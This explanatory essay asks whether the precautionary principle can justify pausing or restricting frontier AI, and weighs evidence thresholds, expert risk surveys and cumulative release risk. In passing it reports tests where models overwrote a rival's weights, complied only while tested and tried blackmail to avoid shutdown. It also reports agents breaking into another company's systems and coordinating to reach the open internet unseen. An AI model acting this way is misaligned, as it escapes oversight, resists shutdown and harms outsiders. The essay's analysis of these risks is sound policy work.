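# Can the precautionary principle justify pausing or restricting frontier AI?

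## What the precautionary principle says and what it is asked to justify

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that share the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat. It developed in environmental policy. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* recounts that, since the 1980s, negotiators have written it into international agreements on matters from chlorofluorocarbons to climate change. Bad experiences with waiting for proof motivated the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

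Can the same reasoning justify pausing or restricting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time? A pause is a temporary halt to the training, internal use or release of these models, by one developer or many. A restriction is any lesser limit, such as restricted access, a waiting period or a cap on computing power.

Developers, campaigners and governments are already proposing such measures, and in some cases imposing them. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by the end of November the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The White House had a plan to vet frontier models before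 their wide release, though Siegler (2026) pointed out in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that no formal agreement to slow down existed.

People who follow the field closely disagree about the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, does not accept that the industry needs to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which adds that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

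### The Rio and Wingspread texts

Arguments about the principle usually start from two documents, and a good deal turns on which of them a speaker has in mind.

Governments adopted the older version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

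Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay, which is scientific uncertainty. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all conforms perfectly to the rule, so long as they do not defend themselves by citing that uncertainty. A government that declines to limit a new AI model because the limit would cost too much has therefore complied with Principle 15, even if its decision is wrong on other grounds. Critics conclude that the principle in this form is true but trivial. Steel disagrees because he reads it as ruling out any decision method that scientific uncertainty would paralyse, such as a regulator's refusal to act until it has firm probabilities.

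The other document is more demanding. In January 1998, 32 scientists, treaty negotiators, scholars and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, and issued a statement, reprinted in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They declared that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and what happens if nobody can. The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

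So the Wingspread statement requires action, whereas Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only rules out one reason for inaction. Wingspread also covers any threat of harm, however minor, and doesn't require measures to be cost-effective. Critics say that a principle this strong would forbid everything, including precautions. For an AI developer, the change in the burden of proof would matter most. Under Principle 15, a developer may go ahead until somebody makes a case against its model, but under the Wingspread statement the developer would have to make the case for it.

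Turner and Hartzell noticed that the statement's passive phrase "should be taken" does not identify who must take the measures or who must pay for them. Even abstaining from an activity has a cost.

Neither document mentions AI. Principle 15 exists "in order to protect the environment", so using it to restrict a language model extends it by analogy. The Wingspread participants asked for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", which applies to AI more directly, at least where the feared harm is to people's health. The analogy may well be good, but it needs an argument, because the record of ignored warnings that makes the principle attractive comes from pollutants and toxic substances.

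### A harm, an evidence threshold and a remedy

The philosophers Neil Manson and Per Sandin analyzed the principle's many formulations and found much the same components in each. In Manson's terms, as Turner and Hartzell report them, every version has a damage condition (the harmful effect an activity might have), a knowledge condition (the state of knowledge about the causal link between the activity and the harm) and a suggested remedy. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence of a threat is needed before precaution applies. The economist Alan Randall turned this structure into a formula, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. If the evidence for a threat exceeds a level E, and the threat is graver than a level T, the remedy should be stronger than a level R.

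The formula has no content until someone fills in the letters. For AI, one version is that if tests show that a model gives real help to a beginner who wants to make a biological weapon, the developer should withhold the model from the public. A second version changes "tests show" to "tests cannot rule out", which would stop many more models. A third keeps the original evidence but requires the developer to delete the model. Each of these is a precautionary principle, and accepting one does not oblige anyone to accept another. A claim that "the precautionary principle" supports a pause is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harm, the evidence and the remedy.

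Steel notes that Sandin added a fourth element, which is how strongly the principle recommends the remedy, that is, whether it requires the precaution or merely permits it. Steel prefers to treat that question separately, asking what the principle recommends before asking whether anyone must comply. Either way, the strength of the recommendation is a large part of the difference between Rio and Wingspread.

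The remedy can also take several forms. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstinence, which means not doing the risky thing, from prevention, which makes the harm less likely, and mitigation, which reduces the amount of harm while the activity continues. They add amelioration, which means repairing the damage afterwards and can count as a precaution if the people responsible set up the means in advance. A pause on AI is temporary abstinence. A restriction will more often be prevention or mitigation. A developer that gives a model only to vetted users lowers the chance of misuse, and one that limits what each user can do with it may reduce the damage when misuse occurs. Showing that a threat calls for precaution is therefore not enough to show that it calls for abstinence.

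### Rules for acting, for believing and for deciding how to decide

People also use the principle to do different jobs, and many disputes about it are really disputes about which job it has.

The precautionary principle may serve as a rule for acting. The philosopher David Resnik's version, for instance, requires reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Applied to a dangerous AI model, such a rule determines whether we should withhold the model, restrict it or release it.

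The principle may instead serve as a rule for what to believe, or at least for what a regulator should take as the basis of a decision. A regulator can raise a false alarm about a harmless substance or clear a harmful one. Ordinary science guards mainly against false alarms, because accepting a false claim distorts later work. Several philosophers hold that regulators should guard more against clearing harmful substances, because that mistake may be disastrous. Their critics reply that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted view of the world. One answer is that regulators can act on a cautious assumption without believing it. Toxicologists, for example, often set a dose for humans by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by 100, without believing that humans are a hundred times as sensitive, and they replace this assumption when better information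 arrives. An AI developer could similarly treat an untested model as dangerous without believing that it is.

Finally, the principle may serve as a rule of procedure for how to reach a decision and who takes part. Wingspread's open process and its shift in the burden of proof are both procedural. Principle 15 can also be read as a procedural rule, since it bars a certain kind of argument without determining the outcome.

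Steel thinks a satisfactory principle must do all three jobs at once. Others accept a principle that does fewer, so they can consistently hold views that sound contradictory. For example, one could support a procedural rule requiring developers to prove to an independent body that their models are safe, yet deny that any general rule determines when that body should order a halt.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

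In ordinary speech, "risk" means any danger, and AI developers mostly use the word that way. Decision theorists use it more narrowly, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three terms.

- **Risk**: we know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Someone who bets on a fair die is in this position.
- **Uncertainty**: we know the possible outcomes, but have no probabilities for them, or only partial or imprecise ones. Someone who buys an old car from a stranger, with no service record, knows that it may run for years or break down next month, and has no figure to put on either.
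- **Ignorance**: we do not know the full set of outcomes. Someone who knocks through the wall of a very old house may find something behind it that was on nobody's list.

We can name some of the feared outcomes of frontier AI, such as AI-aided bioterrorism or the loss of human control over AI systems, and these look like cases of uncertainty. But a new general-purpose model may also do harm in a way that nobody has thought of, which is a case of ignorance. Still, we have some knowledge, because test results and past incidents make certain outcomes more or less plausible. Steel's general view is that in most cases for precaution, we have a vague sense of how likely the outcomes are, but not enough to give them probabilities.

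Deep uncertainty is a broader term for situations in which nobody can give reliable probabilities, or in which experts disagree about how uncertain they should be. The second case matters for AI. If one specialist is confident that careful engineering will keep the danger small and another is equally confident that it will not, a government that must listen to both has good reason to be uncertain, even though neither specialist feels very uncertain.

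### What a pause halts, and who imposes it

"Pause AI" can mean halting training, internal use or release. Training creates the model. Its longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Internal use is use by the developer's own staff, including for research on the model's successor. Release makes the model available to customers or the public.

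The reason for worry determines which of these a halt should cover. If the fear is that a customer will use a model to plan a biological attack, withholding release addresses it directly, and halting all training would need a further reason. Withholding release does not protect against theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) has the model whether or not the developer meant to release it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage according to which Amodei's two main reasons for delaying pretraining were better security for the weights and better alignment (getting the model to pursue the aims its developers intend). If the fear is that models will design ever stronger successors faster than people can check them, the danger arises in internal use, and a model that the public never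 sees could cause all of it.

This separation already exists in practice. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) lists separate holds by the company on pretraining, full internal deployment, the use of new models to build later ones, and public release. According to UA.News, the hold on pretraining was only partial because smaller internal research continued. Amodei's proposals for legislation make similar distinctions and would let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal use, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

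It matters just as much who does the halting. A company that stops alone removes only its own contribution to the danger and falls behind its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An agreement among rivals to stop together would cover more developers, but it might legally count as a cartel. UA.News reported that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A government can bind the developers within its jurisdiction but has much less control over those abroad. Amodei wants binding law but opposes stopping development altogether, arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first. Whether or not he is right about that, his position is consistent, because a company can have enough evidence to delay one training run without a state having enough to forbid everyone's.

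A precautionary argument for a pause or restriction has to name the activity and the actor, and then make or defend the following judgements.

1. How much evidence of danger is enough for precaution to apply?
2. Should the decision concern one release, or a whole series of releases whose dangers add up?
3. Which rule should guide the choice when probabilities are unreliable?
4. Is the measure proportionate, that is, neither too weak for the threat nor too costly for what it achieves?
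5. Does a judgement of proportionality reduce the uncertainty, or does it only move the uncertainty onto other judgements? The claim that it only moves it is the shifting objection.
6. Which test results or incidents should be the trigger, the condition whose fulfilment sets off the pause or restriction?
7. Should some limits apply without waiting for a verdict on each model?
8. Who bears the burden of proof, and what brings the restriction to an end?

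## Setting how much evidence of danger is enough

Requiring more evidence of danger before restricting an AI model reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous models through. Suppose a regulator examines 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. If she restricts only those that fail several tests, she might catch 2 of the 5 and wrongly restrict 1 of the 95 harmless ones. If she restricts every model that fails even one test, she might catch 4 and wrongly restrict 20. Better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake, but with the tests she has, she must choose which kind to make more often.

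### A minimum probability

If the mere possibility of harm were enough to require precautions, we would have to take them against everything we do. Many defenders of the principle therefore add a *de minimis* rule, under which we can ignore risks that are improbable enough. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace the name to a legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to risk in the 1980s, when it argued that regulators should ignore some substances that can in principle cause cancer because they are so unlikely to do so in the quantities people use. Carter and Peterson give the example of certain food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion.

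For a harm as large as human extinction, the minimum would have to be very low. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on sums that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. He thinks the benefits, including AI's help against other threats to our survival, justify a risk that he doesn't consider trivial. Because his figure already depends on weighing risks against benefits, it cannot serve as a preliminary test of whether a threat deserves attention.

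A minimum probability also has to be paired with a second threshold, for how confident we must be in the estimate. Suppose we estimate that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but think there is only a 1% chance that our estimate is right. Carter and Peterson point out that ignoring this risk would be ridiculous, since the true probability could be much higher. But they find no satisfactory way to use the two thresholds together. If we multiply the estimated probability by our confidence in it, the substance looks safer the less we trust our estimate, which is backwards. If we keep the thresholds separate, a tiny loss of confidence can turn a negligible risk into one that calls for precaution, even when the estimated probability has fallen a lot.

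This need for confidence makes it hard to dismiss catastrophic AI risk as negligible, because nobody has enough evidence to be sure that its probability is below one in a billion, or even one in a million. But if the precautionary principle applies to every threat we cannot confidently call negligible, it applies to far too many, including made-up ones.

### Scientific plausibility

Resnik's rule applies to threats that are plausible and serious, and it does not require an estimate of their probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. We can judge those arguments by their coherence, explanatory power, and simplicity, and by the precedents and analogies that support them. A harm can be plausible in this sense even if we think it is almost impossible that it will happen.

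This standard excludes the worry that a new chatbot will disturb the Earth's magnetic field, because nobody can describe how it would. The fear of losing control of AI comes closer to meeting it. Häggström argues that machines could become far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that their goals may conflict with ours unless developers take care to prevent it. He accepts that the timing is open to reasonable debate. Some observations support the claim about goals. In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list tests in which models planned to overwrite a competing model's weights with their own, followed new instructions only while being tested, and attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Researchers had set up these situations, so the results do not show how often such behavior would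 occur elsewhere, but they count as precedents.

A threat can be plausible whether its chance of happening is one in three or one in a million. Resnik's plausibility standard can therefore justify some precaution against loss of control, but it gives little help in choosing between a six-week delay and a ten-year ban.

### A lower standard for regulators than for researchers

The philosophers Stephen John and Martin Peterson, among others, want regulators to guard against missed dangers more than researchers do. They use the ordinary idea of evidence but require less of it when the purpose is protection. Peterson applies this only to decision-makers, who he thinks should aim for beliefs that are likely to protect health, even if those beliefs are somewhat less accurate.

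Suppose a small trial finds that beginners who use a certain model do better at planning a biological attack, but the difference might be due to chance. A researcher should not announce that the model helps attackers, but on John and Peterson's view, a regulator could still limit access to it while someone runs a larger trial. The lower standard still requires some evidence of a threat. We can't run a trial whose outcome is human extinction, so for the gravest threats we can apply the standard only to intermediate steps, such as whether a model gives real help with a weapon or evades supervision.

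How much lower the standard should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a danger causes a loss of M, a false alarm causes a loss of F, and a restriction would prevent the harm, a regulator who wants to minimize expected loss should restrict a model once the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). That threshold is 50% if the losses are equal, and about 0.1% if a missed danger is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. We rarely know the probability of danger, but the formula shows why many people accept weaker evidence as the stakes rise.

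Carter and Peterson argue that lowering the standard in this way is difficult because people disagree about the stakes. An environmental agency may consider the loss of an Alaskan salmon species a severe harm when a construction company does not, and we then need a rule about whose judgment counts. This problem is less serious for human extinction, because the developers would die too, but it applies fully to lesser harms, such as damage to another company's computers.

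### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, using 19,874 addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% answered, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The main question, as worded in the 2023 round and quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which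 Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

The question covers both extinction and a loss of power that humanity might survive, and it sets no date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more narrowly about extinction by 2100 in a months-long tournament in late 2022, where participants tried to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the tournament's results for AI experts and for forecasters with strong track records.

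| Who answered | Outcome | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Even the forecasters' median is thousands of times higher than one in a million, so anyone who takes these figures at face value cannot call the risk negligible. The result is less clear with Aaronson's 2%, because it is above the forecasters' median but below the figures from both groups of AI specialists.

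The reliability of these figures is disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Wording clearly has a large effect on some answers. Portfolio reports that the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The choice of respondents matters too. When organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question about extinction, the mean answer was 50.5%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies now publish less.

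Newer figures often measure something else. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds safeguards. They counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but this measures their views on policy rather than their estimates of danger.

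Some prominent researchers have become more worried this year. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

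### Multiplying the ways to survive

We might do better by breaking the question into parts. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. If AI becomes extremely powerful anyway, we could survive through alignment, where its goals keep it from destroying us. We could also survive through oversight, where we can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy us. On this account, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

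Each route gets a probability of success on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives the chance of failure, and multiplying the four failures gives the chance of destruction:

P(destruction) = (1 − technical plateau) × (1 − cultural plateau) × (1 − alignment) × (1 − oversight)

The philosophers work through several imaginary people's estimates.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
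|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Destruction" here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any real control over our own lives, at any time in the next few thousand years. We therefore cannot compare these results directly with forecasts for 2100.

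If the moderate optimist raises the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 90%, the chance of destruction falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. If she lowers it to 10%, the chance of destruction rises to 11.25%. Disagreement about oversight alone can therefore change the result by a factor of nine. To get below Aaronson's 2% through this change alone, she would need to be more than 84% confident that oversight would work after everything else had failed. The estimates are also conditional. An AI that is already in conflict with us will be harder to supervise, so someone who gives oversight a 50% chance in general should probably give it less once alignment has failed.

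Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, because only strong optimism about the routes to survival brings it lower. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than 75% to keep the risk of destruction under 5%. The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of routes may be incomplete. Many powerful AI systems might exist at once, with the friendly ones restraining the others. Each added route would lower the calculated risk, so the method gives an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that they have left out much. They compare the task to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Once we have considered illness, a better party and a missing babysitter, they argue, some other reason for staying away is unlikely. The comparison seems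 too favorable to me, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of superintelligence.

 We know from long experience why people stay away from parties, and we have no comparable experience of extremely powerful AI.

Bates gets a much lower estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He also combines conditional probabilities, but lets each range widely to reflect how little we know. His best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. Both calculations turn several guesses into one without adding new evidence about AI. Their main benefit is that two people who disagree about the total can find out which guess they disagree about.

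### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. She can point to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and its governance. Otherwise she is offering a personal judgment, and those judgments vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate among the forecasters, and few participants changed their minds.

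Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary events is little evidence that their forecasts of extinction are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anybody noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it.

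Their conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, governments should not restrict AI development on such grounds, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible.

A reader commenting under the essay replies with two good questions. If forecasts are so unreliable, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger? And if policies should do well when the risk is negligible, shouldn't they also do well when it is high? To answer the first question, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to argue from the effects of restrictions, since the unreliability of forecasts supports neither side.

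Defenders of the precautionary principle designed it for cases without reliable probabilities, so showing that the probabilities are unreliable does not refute Resnik's standard. Their unreliability also makes it harder to dismiss the risk as *de minimis*, because someone who cannot tell 1% from one in a million cannot be confident that the risk is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor do succeed against the simpler argument that governments should halt development because a survey's median is 10%. That figure is unreliable, and it is not an estimate of what a halt would achieve. Some respondents may have given low figures because they expect governments to step in, as one of Hanania's readers noticed.

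### Waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments therefore risk imposing useless or harmful measures if they act early, and leaving people unprotected from harm if they wait.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to learn about the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more supportive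 of basing policy on evidence, but they too want governments to help produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

So both sides can support disclosure and testing, but they disagree more about how much a government may do before the results come in. Randall, who devised the formula linking evidence, threat and remedy, offers a way to reduce that disagreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that we should accept weaker evidence for a precaution that is likely to produce more evidence. A delay during which nobody learns anything would therefore need stronger evidence than one during which outsiders test a model.

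### What the 2026 incidents add

Until this year, most evidence about AI systems escaping human control came from arguments and staged tests. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article adds that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later described how hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had coordinated to reach the open internet.

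These incidents prove what people previously had to infer: AI agents can get out of an environment that their developers thought was closed, work together to do so, and damage outsiders while the people in charge are unaware. The threat of unauthorized access to other people's computers now passes every threshold in this section, including the researcher's, because such access has happened. A regulator who wants to limit what agents can reach during tests therefore doesn't need the precautionary principle to overcome doubts about whether the danger is real.

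The evidence about extinction is much less direct. Nobody died, and the incidents do not show that any system could resist a determined effort to shut it down or had a lasting aim of gaining power. METR judged in its August report that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' goals but not very reassuring about supervision, because a system can do great harm in pursuit of a trivial goal without being hostile. We also cannot estimate a rate from a handful of disclosed incidents without knowing how many comparable tests passed without incident and how many escapes went unnoticed.

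The survival calculation shows roughly how much the incidents should change someone's mind. If the moderate optimist lowers her confidence in oversight from 50% to 30%, her estimate of the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. But Cappelen and colleagues also argue that accidents make a ban more likely. If she therefore raises her probability of a cultural plateau from 50% to 60%, her estimate falls to 7%. The incidents do much more to strengthen the case that loss of control is plausible than to settle how probable a catastrophe is.

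## Choosing whether to judge one release or many

Developers release frontier models in series, and each model is usually somewhat more capable than the last. Anyone who applies the precautionary principle has to decide whether to assess the next release by itself or together with the others in its series. The principle does not specify which to do, and the two assessments can lead to opposite conclusions.

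Johanna Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022) raised this as a general problem for the principle. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) applied it to AI in reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Thoma and Vredenburgh argue roughly as follows.

1. A precautionary principle applies only when a harm is both likely enough and severe enough.
2. Harms that meet this condition have typically built up through many decisions over time.
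3. Each decision may add so little that it does not meet the condition by itself.
4. If we assess every decision separately, we may therefore never take precautions, even though the decisions together are dangerous enough to call for them.
5. To prevent this, the principle has to constrain a whole series of decisions. Thoma calls such a principle diachronic, meaning that it applies across time.
6. The usual wording does not identify the series. Two people can therefore accept the same principle and the same probabilities, and still disagree about whether to restrict a model.

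### Eleven releases

Here is an invented example. Every release of a new model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the releases are independent of one another, and precaution applies once the chance reaches 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

No single release comes near the threshold, but the cumulative risk reaches 0.996% after ten releases and crosses the threshold at the eleventh, when it rises to 1.09%. A regulator who assesses each release separately will never restrict any of them, even though the cumulative risk reaches 9.5% after a hundred. If the regulator assesses the series instead, it will step in at the eleventh release, although that model is no more dangerous than the first.

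Vredenburgh thinks that the principle, applied to a single choice, would probably require us to go ahead, because the risk is tiny and the benefits are significant. That seems slightly too strong. If a release does not reach the threshold, the principle does not apply, and we need another rule, such as cost-benefit analysis, to recommend the release. The practical result is the same, though. Vredenburgh adds that we cannot avoid choosing between judging one release and judging many by doing whatever is recommended at both scopes, because the recommendations differ.

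The threshold causes the conflict. If we added up expected benefits and losses instead, ten identical and independent releases would get about the same verdict as one. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that a threshold rule can approve each chemical in a set but reject the set as a whole, even if the chemicals do not interact. The *de minimis* rule, which ignores small enough risks, has a similar weakness. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that anyone who follows it will either ignore something as serious as a person's certain death or need more information than ordinary people have.

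Developers already use narrow scopes. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits it to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the company cannot reduce the danger. Below that level, the company considers the risks and benefits of the individual model. The word "uniquely" narrows the scope further. If a rival's released model already makes an attack possible, a second model that does the same does not uniquely enable it, though it may give more people the means to carry it out.

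### Vague thresholds and past risks

The example is easier than any real case because it sets the threshold at exactly 1%. People usually state the threshold in words such as "serious" or "plausible", which have no exact boundary. Suppose we can say only that the threshold lies somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. The series in the example then crosses it somewhere between about the fifth release and the twentieth, but no particular release takes us across. A regulator may know that she is close to the threshold and still sensibly conclude that one more model makes no difference. She can reason the same way about each later model until she is well past any reasonable threshold. This is why Thoma thinks a principle meant to prevent procrastination can encourage it.

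Thoma's other worry concerns risks already taken. Before the first release, a series of eleven carries a 1.09% chance of catastrophe. After ten releases without one, the eleventh carries only a 0.1% chance. A developer who considers only future risks therefore has no more reason to stop at the eleventh release than at the first. Even if she always considers the next ten releases together, their total risk is 0.996% every time, so she can continue forever.

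It is better to set a limit for a series of releases before it begins, and then keep to it, than to count past risks when judging each new release. Keeping to the limit means stopping at a point where one more release will look harmless. But counting past risks looks odd, since someone who has taken a thousand safe flights has no reason to refuse the next one because of the risks she ran on the others. Some past releases do remain dangerous. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can misuse the model years later, so that remaining risk belongs in any assessment of the future.

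### Shared flaws and rising danger

The total risk changes if the releases are not independent. Suppose that all the models come from the same training method, and there is a 0.1% chance that this method has a hidden flaw that would make any of them cause a catastrophe. Then the risk of the whole series is 0.1%, however long it is, because if the first release is safe, the flaw is absent. In general, if each of eleven releases has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 0.1% and 1.1%. A shared cause can therefore make the total risk much lower, but it also makes a mistaken estimate more serious, because anyone who misjudges the training method misjudges every model that came from it.

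Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If each pair of models in use at the same time adds another 0.01% to the risk, perhaps because criminals can combine the models' abilities, the total risk from the series passes 1% at the eighth release. Testing each model alone would not reveal this extra risk.

If later models carry more risk, the series reaches the threshold sooner, but so do the individual releases. The table compares four invented cases in which the releases are independent, apart from the hidden flaw.

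| Risk of each release | Series reaches 1% at | A single release reaches 1% at |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 11th release | Never |
| 0.1% from one hidden flaw that all the models share | Never | Never |
| Starts at 0.1% and rises by a fifth each time | 7th release | 14th release |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles each time | 4th release | 5th release |

Whether a regulator judges releases separately or as a series matters most when the danger is constant or rises slowly. If the danger doubles with every release, a regulator who judges each release separately acts only one release later than one who judges the series. If it rises by a fifth with every release, the regulator who judges them separately doesn't act until the fourteenth, and by then the first thirteen have together carried a risk of about 4.7%.

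### Decisive and accumulative risk

In all these cases, any one release might cause the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that catastrophe could also happen without any such single cause. She calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor but which together may do irreversible damage.

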